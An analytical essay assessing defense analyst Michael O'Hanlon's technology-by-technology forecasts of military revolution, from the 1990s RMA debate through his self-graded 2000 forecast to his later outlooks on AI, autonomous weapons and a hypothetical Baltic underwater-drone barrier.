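# Michael O'Hanlon on claims of military revolution, and what his record says about judging claims for military AI

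## The 1990s debate and O'Hanlon's forecast of 2000

Michael O'Hanlon is an American defense analyst at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Since the 1990s he has argued that people should test claims of a technological revolution in warfare by checking each technology separately. He did this at length in a 2000 book, where he forecast that most military technology would improve only moderately by 2020. In 2018 he graded that forecast and, using the same method, wrote that the next two decades might be more revolutionary than the last two because of computers, robotics and perhaps artificial intelligence (AI). Many current claims about military AI resemble those made about computers and sensors in the 1990s, so his record, including its errors, is relevant to judging them.

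O'Hanlon's curriculum vitae lists a physics degree, a master's in engineering with a thesis on missile defense, and a doctorate in public and international affairs, all from Princeton. He worked at the Congressional Budget Office from 1989 to 1994, mostly on nuclear weapons and Middle East security, and moved to Brookings in October 1994.

### The case for a revolution

A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a change in technology, organization and tactics large enough to make older ways of fighting obsolete. The usual examples come from the 1930s and 1940s: blitzkrieg, carrier aviation, amphibious assault and nuclear weapons. Blitzkrieg is the most instructive. In May 1940, five days after the German offensive began, the French premier telephoned Churchill to say that France was beaten, according to FitzSimonds and van Tol (1994), two Navy commanders in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment.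 Both sides had tanks, airplanes and radios, but Germany had also worked out a doctrine for using them together and built armored divisions around it.

Krepinevich (1994), in *Cavalry to Computer*, counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century, starting with the archers and pikemen who ended the dominance of heavy cavalry. His demanding standard required new technology, new systems, new operational ideas and new organization to come together. The result was often a tenfold or greater gain in military effectiveness.

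Krepinevich argued in The National Interest that, by that standard, the Gulf War of 1991 was not a revolution, even though the American victory was lopsided. The United States dropped about nine thousand laser-guided bombs in the war, roughly as many as it had dropped on Southeast Asia in one 1972 campaign. He saw the war as a precursor, like the battle of Cambrai in 1917, where British tanks and planes broke the German line within hours but the British had no plan for what to do next. On this reading, the 1990s resembled the early 1920s, when armies had glimpsed what the new technology could do but had not yet developed the doctrine for using it.

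The best argument for acting early was that a military that missed an RMA might not find out until the next war. Britain led the world in both armored and carrier warfare after the First World War but lost both leads. Japan built a first-rate naval air arm with an economy less than a fifth the size of America's. FitzSimonds and van Tol added that ships and aircraft stay in service for decades, so in 1994 the Pentagon was already choosing many of the main weapons it would have in 2025.

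Computers made people think that the next military revolution had begun. They based the expected pace of change on Moore's Law, the observation that computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months. In *Transforming Defense* (1997), the National Defense Panel, which Congress had ordered and on which Krepinevich sat, placed the United States "on the cusp of a military revolution" and described a new cycle of technology about every eighteen months. The panel expected sensors and networks to find and track far more targets over far larger areas, and so dissipate the "fog of war" for whoever used them well. It wanted faster, stealthier forces with longer reach and fewer supplies to haul, and it put the cost of transformation at $5 to 10 billion a year. It also expected a contest between "finders" and "hiders", and warned that information superiority would not be easy to achieve.

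Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka were less guarded in January 1998, when they set out the idea of network-centric warfare, in which a force links its sensors, commanders and weapons so that they all work from shared information. In a critical reply, *War Isn't A Rational Business*, Colonel T. X. Hammes of the Marine Corps took them to predict that whoever owned the network would have total dominance and that enemies would have no choice but to submit. He also noted that they relied on studies of business firms.

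### Twenty-nine technologies

O'Hanlon thought that most of this rested on premises about technology that somebody could check, and that nobody had checked systematically. In the first chapter of his book, which Brookings (2016) has posted online, he boiled them down to four:

- Computers and electronics would make major advances in weapons possible.
- Sensors would bring battlefield transparency, meaning that they could find and track nearly everything in a combat area.
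- Platforms, the major vehicles, ships and aircraft that carry weapons and sensors, would become drastically lighter, faster and stealthier.
- New kinds of weapons, such as directed-energy beams, would enter wide use.

To test them, O'Hanlon (2000) surveyed 29 military technologies in *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare*. For each, he asked what basic physics allows, then read the scientific, engineering and defense literature to see where research stood. He later explained in Defense News (2021) that he took his first estimates to experts for comment, some of them at the national weapons laboratories. Finally, he graded how far he expected each technology to advance by 2020.

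O'Hanlon explained in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018) that he chose twenty years because many defense systems take a couple of decades to develop. A good deal of what forces will have in twenty years is therefore already visible in laboratories. He graded only deployable technology, meaning technology that forces can use in the field, so laboratory results and prototypes did not count.

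The grades were moderate, high and revolutionary, and the 2018 paper defines them roughly. Moderate change improves speed, range, lethality or whatever matters most for the technology by a few percent to a couple of tens of percent over twenty years. High change improves it by perhaps 50 to 100 percent. Revolutionary change lets forces carry out important battlefield tasks that they could not even attempt before.

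| Group | Revolutionary | High | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | none | chemical; biological | optical, infrared and ultraviolet; radar and radio; sound, sonar and motion; magnetic; particle beams |
| Computers and communications | hardware; software | radio; laser communications | none |
| Projectiles, propulsion and platforms | none | robotics | missiles; explosives; fuels; jet engines; internal-combustion engines; rockets; ships; armor; stealth |
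| Other weapons | none | radio-frequency; nonlethal; biological | other weapons of mass destruction; particle beams; electric guns; lasers; long-range kinetic-energy weapons |

That makes two revolutionary grades, eight high and nineteen moderate. O'Hanlon rightly called the scale subjective and somewhat imprecise. It has no grade for an improvement of 35 percent, and the top grade is for the ability to do a new task, while the other two are for doing an existing task better. Still, a forecast on this scale is much easier to check twenty years later than the phrase "on the cusp of a military revolution".

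O'Hanlon gave both of his revolutionary grades to computing, and gave the lowest grade to nine of the ten technologies in the group that includes engines, armor and ships. He therefore accepted the premise about computers. He rejected the premises about battlefield transparency and drastically lighter platforms as wrong or badly overstated. He was skeptical of the one about new weapons, but thought it too early to be sure.

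### Oceans and tanks

O'Hanlon used physics to check some analysts' suggestion that new sensors would make the oceans transparent and leave submarines with nowhere to hide. Water absorbs electromagnetic radiation, including radio waves, infrared and visible light. Only blue-green light has a realistic chance of getting deeper than 100 meters. Almost no radiation gets further than 100 to 200 meters down, and submarines can go deeper than that.

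More power does not help much, because the loss compounds with distance. If a beam falls to a tenth of its strength over a given distance in water, making the lamp ten times as bright extends its reach by only that distance. A beam that must bounce off a hull and come back loses strength both ways. O'Hanlon mentions one partial exception, extremely low frequency radio waves, which go nearly ten times as deep as visible light. Navies have used these to send slow messages to submarines, but such long waves are poor at picking out an object the size of a hull.

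That leaves sound, which carries well in water. O'Hanlon judged sonar to be a mature technology with little prospect of major improvement. In 2018 he noted that prominent active sonars, which send out a pulse and pick up the echo, still often had detection ranges of less than 10 kilometers.

In the other example, some RMA proponents expected thin-skinned vehicles moving at up to 200 kilometers an hour to replace the heavy armor of the 1990s, including the American Abrams tank. These vehicles would survive by locating the enemy and staying out of the way. O'Hanlon asked what would have to improve for this to work, and found little in engine or armor trends to suggest that it would. In an earlier Brookings paper, *Beware the "RMA'nia!"*, he had written that engine efficiency was improving gradually, and that the race between armor and antitank weapons was vigorous but showed few signs of making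 much lighter vehicles possible.

The plan also needed sensors good enough to substitute for armor. A crew that relies on its network for protection has to know about an antitank missile before an enemy fires it, but O'Hanlon pointed out that the enemy can keep the missile hidden in a truck or a cave until then.

These arguments are not equally strong. No amount of spending will change the physical limit on light in seawater, but the verdicts on sonar, engines and armor are based on research trends, which could change. O'Hanlon grades both kinds of judgment on the same scale, so a reader has to check his reasoning to see whether a "moderate" rests on a law of nature or an informed guess.

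### Why fast computers were not enough

O'Hanlon argued that revolutionary change in computing need not revolutionize warfare, because a computer can only work with the data it gets. A faster network between a sensor and a gun helps little if the sensor has missed the target or mistaken a truck for a tank. In the Gulf War, radars on American F-15E aircraft had trouble telling trucks from tanks, and dust, smoke and bad weather degraded the infrared and laser systems. American troops fighting Somali militias in Mogadishu in the early 1990s spotted and targeted only about two of 60 mortars quickly enough to destroy them. The Brookings paper quotes Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, as saying, "We had information dominance in Somalia."

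The same reasoning applies to transport and organization. Troops still have to get to the war in ships and aircraft whose engines improve slowly, and an army has to reorganize its units and retrain its officers before new equipment changes how it fights. O'Hanlon and the proponents agreed on the need for reorganization and retraining. Both held that people make revolutions deliberately, using technology that may have been available for years.

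That shared ground is also the weakest part of his argument. He defended his focus on technology by noting that each of Krepinevich's ten revolutions had involved at least one major development in weaponry. This shows that revolutions need new technology, but not that they need it on many fronts at once, and the count of two in 29 is evidence against an RMA only if they do. O'Hanlon conceded in 2018 that, in theory, a few radical advances could link existing weapons in new ways and have revolutionary effects.

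Blitzkrieg looks a lot like such a case, and O'Hanlon's earlier paper had listed it among the revolutions that came from changes in how militaries linked their technologies. He replied that the revolutions of the Second World War still depended on radically new capabilities in several fields, including airpower, communications and submarines, and that a new version of Windows on a faster machine did not look equal to them. That is a fair argument about likelihood. But his 29 separate grades did not cover what two technologies might do together, and he later attributed his main error, on robotics, to this omission.

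### The advice and its first reviewer

O'Hanlon's budget advice followed from the grades. Since platforms were improving slowly, he saw no reason for the Pentagon to replace them wholesale. It could buy electronics, computers and communications, which were improving fast and cost less, and keep up research and experiments. It could do this within the existing budget and without giving up its commitments in Korea, the Persian Gulf or the Balkans. According to FitzSimonds (2001), whose review *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare* shares the book's title, his advice meant cutting planned purchases of new fighters such as the F-22 and F/A-18E/F by up to two-thirds.

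O'Hanlon's position was surprisingly close to the other camp's. He and the National Defense Panel both questioned the plans for tactical aircraft, though for opposite reasons. The panel feared that a revolution would make the new planes obsolete, while O'Hanlon doubted that they were enough of an advance to be worth the price. He also compared the early 2000s to the 1920s rather than the 1930s, which was almost exactly Krepinevich's comparison. The two sides disagreed largely about urgency. O'Hanlon put the burden of proof on those who wanted radical change now, because the United States had already spent about $30 billion a year on military research through the Cold War, and continuing as before would mean continuing to innovate.

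The reviewer, James FitzSimonds, had co-written the 1994 article on the emerging RMA, so his verdict that O'Hanlon's basic thesis was "certainly valid" carries some weight. One of his reasons was that no military service had committed itself to major change, as O'Hanlon had pointed out. FitzSimonds took this as evidence that the proponents had not made their case. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because a service resisting a good idea would behave the same way, as his own article had warned.

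FitzSimonds objected to O'Hanlon's evidence. The technical judgments relied heavily on newspapers and popular periodicals such as *Army Times* and *Aviation Week*. O'Hanlon said he had shown his findings to weapons scientists, but he neither named them nor reported whether they agreed, and he did not state his own qualifications. The recommendations were often vague. O'Hanlon wanted up to $2 billion a year for "internet capabilities" in combat units, and FitzSimonds could not tell whether this meant the commercial internet, classified networks or something else.

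The later papers address part of this. The footnotes of the 2018 retrospective cite a textbook on electrodynamics, a journal history of infrared detectors, a Congressional Budget Office study of space radar and reports from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, but also manufacturers' pages and a submarine enthusiast's blog. But O'Hanlon identified his experts only by the kind of place where they work, both in 2018 and in Defense News in 2021. He said in 2021 that his access to them came from years in the field and Brookings' connections, and that other people could repeat only the first two steps, the physics and the reading. A reader therefore cannot tell how much the laboratories changed his grades. His advice also stayed general. In the 2021 essay he allowed that the Pentagon might have to shift its funding quickly if new opportunities emerged, but he named no program that should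 lose money.

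## How the forecast fared, 2001 to 2018

The first wars after O'Hanlon's forecast seemed to support those who believed a military revolution was under way. In Afghanistan in 2001, small teams of American special forces located Taliban and al-Qaida positions and directed aircraft to them. In 2003, an invasion force far smaller than the one that fought Iraq in 1991 brought down Saddam Hussein's government within weeks.

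Krepinevich declined to call this the revolution, though he had as much to gain as anyone from doing so. His article *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) still gave the case for it. Only 7 percent of the bombs dropped on Iraq in 1991 had precision guidance, against about 60 percent in Afghanistan and 70 percent in the 2003 Iraq war. In 1991 the military needed several days to draw up its list of targets, and then had to fly the list to the aircraft carriers because the services' communications systems did not work together. By 2003 it could sometimes strike within minutes of a reported sighting, and its Predator drones carried missiles.

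But Krepinevich argued that a military revolution replaces one way of fighting with another, and that these wars mostly showed the United States getting better at the existing one. In 1972 a small number of American advisers had used air power to stop an offensive by North Vietnam, a much stronger enemy than the Taliban. The Iraqi army of 2003 fought with old tanks and no air support, and he doubted it could have matched the German army of 1940. The real test would be an enemy with missiles that could destroy the ports and air bases American forces depend on, or with mines, submarines and antiship missiles in narrow seas. In a large American exercise in 2002, a minor adversary armed in this way damaged or destroyed more than a dozen ships of a Navy battle group.

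This was consistent with what Krepinevich had said about the Gulf War, and he named particular dangers to watch for. But while O'Hanlon's forecast had a deadline, Krepinevich gave no date, so nobody can show that the revolution he predicted has failed to happen.

O'Hanlon had doubts about copying the Afghan campaign in Iraq. In Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* (2003), he thought it unlikely that special forces and air power alone could win there, because the Iraqi army was huge compared with the internal opposition and knew how to shelter from aircraft in cities. He later judged that the invasion force Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld sent was close to the right size. He thought Rumsfeld's great mistake was discarding the existing plans for stabilizing the country afterwards.

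The long insurgencies that followed pushed the debate aside. According to *The Likely Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), a report the Pentagon later released, very few people in the American security establishment gave much thought to military revolutions in 2008 or 2009.

### Simple sums and their limits

O'Hanlon's 2009 book, *The Science of War*, is a textbook on analyzing defense questions with basic data and fairly simple mathematics. Its fourth chapter opens with a critical look at the RMA. Reviewing the book in the Australian Army Journal, Mark Thomson called that section's conclusions "a useful antidote" to breathless claims that the future was about to break with the past. The book also covers budgets, combat models, logistics, space, missile defense and nuclear weapons. Thomson counted fifteen worked questions, including whether B-52 or B-2 bombers are better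 value and how large a force it would take to secure Indonesia.

O'Hanlon (2009) defended simple models with an example from the Gulf War when he presented *The Science of War* at the Carnegie Council. Some Pentagon models had predicted 10,000 to 30,000 American deaths. His former professors and other analysts, working on notepads, overestimated the deaths by a factor of only two or three. He thought they did better because they knew their own assumptions, while users of a huge computer model often did not know what its builders had put into it.

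Stephen Biddle, a defense analyst, later investigated why a model of one tank battle, 73 Easting, had been wrong. The model's builders had assumed that Iraqi crews would use their Soviet equipment properly. But the Iraqis posted no observers ahead of their line, stayed out of their tanks for fear of air strikes, and dug in so badly that piles of dirt gave away their positions. With those mistakes included, the model produced the lopsided American victory that had occurred. This is a problem for anyone who wants to forecast war from technology, including O'Hanlon, because no survey of tank engines and armor would have revealed those mistakes.

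O'Hanlon calculated how many troops Afghanistan would need under General David Petraeus's 2006 counterinsurgency manual, which called for one counterinsurgent for every 50 inhabitants. For a country of about 30 million people, that meant 600,000. Petraeus could expect about half that number, most of them Afghans, and planned to concentrate them in the south and east, where the insurgency was strongest. Early in 2009 the generals thought that roughly 68,000 Americans might be enough. About six months later General Stanley McChrystal seemed to want 90,000 to 100,000 for the same job. The formula didn't help choose between these figures, since either left the total far short of 600,000. O'Hanlon supported McChrystal, but he advised officers to drop the formula and explain to Congress which areas still lacked troops.

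O'Hanlon's record on Iraq shows how a forecast can come out right for the wrong reason. Before the invasion he estimated, in Brookings' *Counting Casualties*, that about 100 to 5,000 Americans would die. The top of that range is fifty times the bottom, which made it hard to miss. The publisher of his book *The Science of War* describes his fatality predictions as "vindicated", but O'Hanlon told the Carnegie audience that his method had been wrong. He had imagined a few months of fighting, and the United States instead lost several thousand people over six years, in an insurgency he had not foreseen.

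He still thought the exercise had been worth doing. It forced him to work out a plausible bad case, which led him to argue for a large force while others were predicting a "cakewalk". In Brookings' *Overthrowing Saddam*, he had estimated that the invasion would cost about $50 billion and the occupation $5 billion to $20 billion a year, and warned that the occupation might be the greater concern.

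Jonathan Caverley (2010), reviewing *The Science of War* in Perspectives on Politics, suggested that the book might be more valuable as a record of "the type of military thinking that gets states into trouble". A member of the Carnegie audience had earlier worried that such models encourage war. O'Hanlon replied that the arithmetic had had the opposite effect in the 1980s, when it showed that no missile defense could meaningfully blunt a Soviet attack. He accepted that numbers can mislead and gave the example of Vietnam, where body counts and estimates of enemy supplies had encouraged the heavy bombing and shelling that helped the enemy recruit.

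O'Hanlon took the same cautious view of technology in *The Future of Land Warfare* (2015), which looked ahead to roughly 2020 through 2040. He worried that American strategists, tired of Iraq and Afghanistan and impressed by drones and special forces, had stopped thinking about ground combat. Dave Mattingly, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Future of Land Warfare*, quotes O'Hanlon's judgment that technology would "not radically change how forces are sized and structured" for most ground missions.

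### Grading his own homework

In 2018 O'Hanlon returned to the 29 technologies in his 2000 forecast and graded each one again, this time on how far it had actually advanced. He changed ten of the grades and kept the other 19. He gave himself an A-minus overall, "at the risk of provoking hecklers".

| Forecast in 2000 | Moderate in 2018 | High in 2018 | Revolutionary in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (19) | 17 | 2 | 0 |
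| High (8) | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Revolutionary (2) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Computing advanced as fast as O'Hanlon expected. A chip held roughly 10 million transistors in 2000 and more than a billion by 2015. Processors became cheap and small enough to guide aircraft, and even mortar rounds could steer themselves by satellite navigation.

The technologies that O'Hanlon had expected to improve slowly mostly did. Car engines produced about a third more horsepower for their size. The F-22 fighter has roughly the same top speed as the F-16, a generation older, and large warships still travel at around 30 knots, much as they did a century ago. Putting a pound of payload into orbit cost about what it had in the Apollo years, though O'Hanlon thought that reusable rockets might soon change this. Submarines also remained hard to find. In 2006 a Chinese diesel submarine surfaced about five miles from an American aircraft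 carrier that had not detected it.

Many of these forecasts were easy to make, as O'Hanlon admitted. The F-35 fighter, the Virginia-class submarine and the Ford-class carrier were all in research or development by 2000, so he thought "predictions" was almost too grand a word for his statements about major platforms.

O'Hanlon's forecasts were least accurate for the eight technologies he had expected to make high progress. Robotics made more progress than that, and the other seven made only moderate progress. The main chemical detector in a 2017 Pentagon report used technology from around 2000, and a new biological detector still needed up to 15 minutes to identify a narrow range of germs. Soldiers carried many of the same radios as before. Nonlethal and microwave weapons existed, but troops still relied on bullets when they faced a suspicious truck.

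Two technologies moved up from moderate to high. Better algorithms helped radar satellites pick out moving vehicles on the ground, and some air-to-air missiles could now reach 200 miles.

### Is A-minus the right grade?

O'Hanlon's forecasts were right for 19 of 29 technologies, or 66 percent. Someone who did no research and predicted "moderate" for every technology would have been right for 24, or 83 percent. O'Hanlon did not calculate a hit rate himself; both figures here are based only on the grades in his table.

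O'Hanlon still does worse than the lazy forecaster when near misses get partial credit. He missed ten technologies by one grade each, for a total of ten. The lazy forecaster would have missed two by one grade and three by two grades, for a total of eight. O'Hanlon's "high" grade was especially uninformative. Of the technologies he marked high, 88 percent turned out moderate, nearly the same as the 89 percent for those he marked moderate.

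A hit count still understates O'Hanlon's success because it gives a correct call on explosives the same weight as a correct call on computers. The forecast was meant to identify the few technologies that might transform war. O'Hanlon named only two, and both were among the three that he later judged revolutionary. The lazy forecaster would have identified none of the three, and a military that followed that forecast would have had no reason to favor electronics over engines.

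Even here he deserves only modest credit, because everyone in the 1990s debate knew that computers were improving quickly, and Moore's Law was the proponents' favorite evidence. His distinctive claim was that most other technologies would not keep up with computers, and 17 of his 19 moderate grades held. His opponents also expected rapid progress in rockets, ground vehicles and much else. He did far better than they did on those technologies, but they never filled in a table like his, so nobody can score them on the same scale.

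The bigger problem is that O'Hanlon wrote the forecast, chose the scale and graded the results. Some of his grades are hard to reconcile with his own evidence. He reported that modern fighter engines might have twice the thrust of those a generation earlier, a 100 percent improvement that belongs in his "high" range, but he left jet engines at moderate. Infrared detectors had up to 100 times as many pixels as 20 years before, and he wrote that people could debate whether this was revolutionary change or rapid improvement of existing ideas. Yet he left the whole category of optical, infrared and ultraviolet sensors at moderate, a grade that fits neither description. Raising those two grades to high would cut his score to 17 of 29, or 59 percent.

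There may be good answers to this. A detector with more pixels still cannot see through a wall, and O'Hanlon cared about what forces could do in the field. But he did not define in 2000 exactly what would count as moderate for each technology, so a reader can't tell whether he applied that standard evenly. That makes the A-minus weak evidence that his method works. The engine figures, launch costs and detector times are much better evidence because other people can check them.

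### Robots and hackers

O'Hanlon admitted to two important misses. One was in robotics, where he had expected progress to be high but by 2018 thought it had been revolutionary. Drones could search for al-Qaida members and kill them without risking a pilot's life, and a government could use them with less political attention than other forces would attract.

Part of his explanation is that computers became powerful and small at the same time, so engineers could put them into many kinds of machine. He had looked at technologies one by one and underestimated what they would do together.

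The wars that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, are the other part of the explanation. They gave the American military urgent reasons to arm drones and improve other robots, and a chance to test them in combat. But urgent need alone did not guarantee new technology. The military also rushed heavily armored trucks into service to protect troops from roadside bombs, and O'Hanlon pointed out that these mostly used old technology. Drones advanced further because the computers they needed were ready when the war created demand.

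He also called the changes in robotics important but "niche", and noted that drones had generally not displaced older systems. These judgments can be consistent with the revolutionary grade, his highest, because it requires only important new tasks, while an RMA has to make older ways of fighting obsolete. Armed drones could meet the first standard by 2018 without coming close to the second.

His other miss was cyber vulnerability, the danger that an enemy will break into the computers on which weapons and supplies depend. He suggested that it might be the most consequential development of the period. It was not one of the 29 technologies, so missing it did not affect his score, and even a perfect score would not show that the forecast had included the most important development.

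The cause here was almost the opposite of the one in robotics. Armed forces put computers into nearly everything they operated, often using civilian software with known flaws. For years they gave little thought to how an enemy might exploit them. People in the 1990s knew that computers were vulnerable, but many expected the problem to pass as the technology matured. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned in 2013 that in a full-scale war American guns and missiles might fail to fire or hit American troops instead. A retired Army logistics general told O'Hanlon that his service had lost track of its supplies in 1991 and done much better in 2003, but that a cyberattack could return it to "the dark ages".

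Progress in computing, which O'Hanlon forecast correctly, may have made some forces less dependable. He said "may" because no recent war between advanced militaries had shown how serious the weaknesses were. Krepinevich had at least raised the issue in 2003, when he noted that America's information infrastructure was the world's most advanced and, by some accounts, among the most vulnerable.

O'Hanlon concluded that forecasting a single technology is much easier than foreseeing how armed forces will combine several and reorganize around them. That is a fair diagnosis, but forecasters can't learn from it what to do differently, and he kept the same three grades in his next forecast, for 2020 to 2040.

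## AI enters the forecast, 2018 to 2022

O'Hanlon published his next forecast, *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, in September 2018, together with the paper that graded his last one. He kept his original 29 technologies and added ten. Four of the new ones concern computing: AI and big data, offensive cyber operations, quantum computing, and the "internet of things", which links many devices into one system. The other six are satellites, battery-powered engines, chemical weapons, nanomaterials, 3D printing, and drugs and devices that enhance human performance.

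The additions doubled the number of categories for computers and communications from four to eight. They filled the gap he had found in cyber, but they also make it hard to compare the number of revolutionary grades in this forecast with the number in the first, which gave that grade to two of 29 categories. Progress that once counted only under software can now also count under AI, networks and cyber operations.

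O'Hanlon also defined revolutionary change in two ways. His introduction says it must make older ways of fighting obsolete, but in the note to his table of grades he kept the looser test that armed drones had already passed. Military AI could also pass only the looser test, so anyone grading this forecast in 2040 will have to choose a definition first.

### Why it might happen this time

O'Hanlon expected computers and robotics to keep changing fast, with breakthroughs in AI and big data. He thought swarms of robots, used as both sensors and weapons, might "truly come of age". He also saw the potential for revolutionary change in biological weapons, because scientists were learning to build viruses from DNA and nobody had a good way to verify compliance with the treaty that bans such weapons. He expected no dramatic change in most sensors and vehicles.

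O'Hanlon's reasoning is much more detailed for the technologies he expected to advance slowly than for AI. For radar, he used the curvature of the Earth to calculate that the distance to the horizon in miles is about 90 times the square root of the radar's altitude in miles. Radar on an aircraft nine miles up can therefore detect a ship up to about 270 miles away, and better software will not extend that range. For ships, he noted that drag rises faster than speed. A transport ship that could travel at 55 knots might need four to eight times the power of today's large transports and carry a quarter of the payload, so it would need 16 to 32 times as much power per ton of payload.

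He had no calculation like this for AI. He described AI systems as computers that learn by trial and error, if they can find out when they are right. He mentioned Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to pick out objects in images, and reported that the Pentagon's annual spending on AI, quantum computing and related work rose from $5.6 billion in 2012 to $7.4 billion in 2017. He then judged the odds of major breakthroughs to be high, and cited a magazine article called "Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?" in a footnote.

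AI has advanced enormously since then, so this was a good guess. But his method contributed little to the guess, because the method starts from physical limits and he had none to offer for AI.

He concluded that the RMA might be back and that "the revolution may really happen this time". One reason was great-power rivalry. Al-Qaida and the Taliban could not jam American communications or attack satellites, but China and Russia could, and both could afford to compete in new weapons. Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and a senior Pentagon official had said that China had conducted 20 times as many tests of them as the United States. O'Hanlon thought such a contest would reward innovators and expose weaknesses far more than the wars since 2001 had.

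His other conditions were that the technologies work well together and that armed forces and political leaders find good ways to use them. He wrote that the changes "may or may not add up to a revolution", a claim that no outcome could prove wrong. His forecasts for individual technologies are easier to test.

In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *War in Taiwan*, O'Hanlon used armed drones to explain how organizations adapt. The Air Force had unmanned aircraft in the 1990s but preferred to drop weapons from piloted planes, partly for cultural reasons. After September 11, the CIA armed drones because it had specific people to find and kill and no budget for a fleet of stealth aircraft. The Air Force then followed because it could not accept being second best at attack from the air. O'Hanlon concluded that some overlap between agencies is healthy, and that civilian leaders should listen to dissenters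 without assuming they are right. This advice is sensible, but a forecaster can't use it to predict which agency will move first, or when.

O'Hanlon still doubted that there would be a revolution on the scale of the Second World War's. In Defense News he gave two reasons: nuclear weapons would still be the ultimate deterrent, and the age of precision strike and robotics had already begun about 30 years earlier. The second reason is weak, since tanks were more than 20 years old when blitzkrieg made them decisive.

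### Rail guns and rockets

O'Hanlon listed rail guns and reusable rockets among the technologies that might advance "very fast". Their record since 2018 suggests that he was too hopeful about rail guns and perhaps too cautious about rockets.

A rail gun launches a projectile with electromagnetic force instead of explosive propellant. O'Hanlon wrote that rail guns were making considerable strides, might soon replace traditional guns on some major ships, and could reach 100 miles or more. The US Navy stopped work on its rail gun in 2021. Japan test-fired one from a ship in 2023, and in December 2025 President Trump announced a new class of battleship that is supposed to carry one, so rail guns could still enter service by 2040. But "soon" was wrong, and O'Hanlon should have avoided the mistake by applying his own rule about deployable technology, since the Navy had only a promising prototype.

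O'Hanlon was more careful about rockets, because companies had promised large savings in the 1990s and not delivered them. SpaceX claimed that its Falcon Heavy would cut costs by more than 75 percent compared with the older Delta IV. O'Hanlon thought a net reduction of 25 percent was a more realistic goal for the foreseeable future.

SpaceX now reuses its boosters routinely, and some have flown more than 30 times. Whether it has exceeded O'Hanlon's 25 percent figure depends on the starting point, which he did not specify. The Falcon Heavy sells for a fraction of what a large Delta IV cost. But the advertised price of the smaller Falcon 9 rose from $62 million in 2018 to $67 million in 2022, which was only a small cut after inflation. SpaceX therefore seems to have kept much of the saving from reuse. In 2022 O'Hanlon still listed rockets among the technologies changing much more slowly than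 digital ones.

### Robots that decide when to fire

In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, estimated that the United States was about a decade away from being able to build a robot that could decide when to shoot and whom to kill. He added that it had no plans to build one.

O'Hanlon thought that armed forces would probably let some robots decide when to use force even if nobody built Selva's. He reasoned that if a swarm can find and attack a weak point within seconds, a defender who needs a person to approve each shot may be too late. A country could refuse to attack with lethal swarms and still want them for defense. O'Hanlon's example was a swarm that shields Seoul from North Korean artillery, where many shells would arrive at once. He called the subject "highly fraught" and wanted careful ethical and legal oversight.

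He also thought international limits would be hard to negotiate, even if they were desirable. Russia opposed them, and other countries probably would too. In Brookings' *The role of AI in future warfare*, he added that compliance would be hard to verify and that the United States would have strong incentives to build weapons that could use lethal force on their own under some conditions.

His 2018 forecast, however, contains some evidence that arms control can slow a military technology without perfect legal force. He credited the Chemical Weapons Convention with limiting research on chemical agents, and the nuclear test ban with impeding new work on nuclear explosives, even though the test ban treaty has never entered into force and the United States has not ratified it. But a nuclear test is easy to detect, while a software change could let a drone attack without the human approval it needed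 the day before. That makes autonomous weapons more like biological weapons, for which O'Hanlon saw verification as a continuing problem.

In *Military Innovation and Technological Change*, O'Hanlon (2022) returned to Selva's estimate and wrote that the robot was "likely still close to a decade away". Selva had put the date at about 2026 and O'Hanlon now put it at about 2031, so the expected date had slipped by about five years in a little over five years. Most of the 2022 brief repeats the 2018 forecast, but this sentence is new, and it is cautious for someone who expected rapid progress in AI.

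This is weak evidence that progress had stalled, though, because the estimates were loose, came from two different people, and did not define what the robot would have to be able to do. Some older weapons already choose targets in a limited sense. The American sensor fuzed weapon scatters small munitions that detect vehicles and fire at them, and O'Hanlon thought it was better described as a robotic weapon than as a cluster bomb. The robot that still seemed a decade away was presumably one that could make much harder choices, such as telling a soldier from a civilian.

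### The approach to Riga

O'Hanlon's most detailed example of AI in war comes from the Brookings essay, which he based on his book *The Senkaku Paradox* (2019). In the scenario, set before 2040, Russian troops without insignia seize a farming village in eastern Estonia or Latvia, and NATO has to decide whether to ship an army to the Baltic to retake it. Russia releases armed underwater drones from Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic coast, and they travel to the approaches of ports such as Riga and wait for transport ships.

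The water near Riga is about 40 miles wide. O'Hanlon envisioned a picket line of drones across it, three to five miles offshore, where the water is at least 100 feet deep and a submerged drone is hard to see. He assumed that each drone could strike about as far as an American Mark 48 torpedo, which can typically lock on to a target 4,000 yards (about 2.3 miles) away. That would allow a spacing of one to five miles. He chose one mile so that several drones could fire at the same ship, so each line would need 40 drones. For several lines, he estimated 200 to 500 drones, costing no more than several hundred million dollars.

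He gave no price per drone, but the total implies roughly $1 million each. For comparison, he noted that drug traffickers had built semisubmersible boats with a ten-ton cargo capacity for less than that.

O'Hanlon also suggested multiplying the number by two, three or four to allow for breakdowns and for drones that NATO destroys. The table applies his assumptions to five picket lines.

| Spacing | Drones per line | In range of a ship crossing one line | Five lines, no losses | Doubled for losses | Quadrupled for losses |
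|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 miles | 8 | 0 or 1 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| 2 miles | 20 | 2 or 3 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| 1 mile | 40 | 4 or 5 | 200 | 400 | 800 |

At $1 million per drone, even the largest force in the table would cost about $800 million, which Russia could afford. At five-mile spacing the line has small gaps, because each drone covers only about 4.5 miles. If a cheap drone had half the reach of a Mark 48, a ship would still pass within range of two or three drones in each line at one-mile spacing.

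Numbers alone make this barrier hard to wear down. Suppose NATO disables three-quarters of the drones at random. A ship crossing five lines at one-mile spacing passes within range of at least 20 drones, and the chance that all of them are dead is 0.75 to the 20th power, or about 0.3 percent. At five-mile spacing it passes within range of five at most, and the chance is at least 24 percent. None of this requires any AI. (Being in range of a working drone isn't the same as being sunk, of course.)

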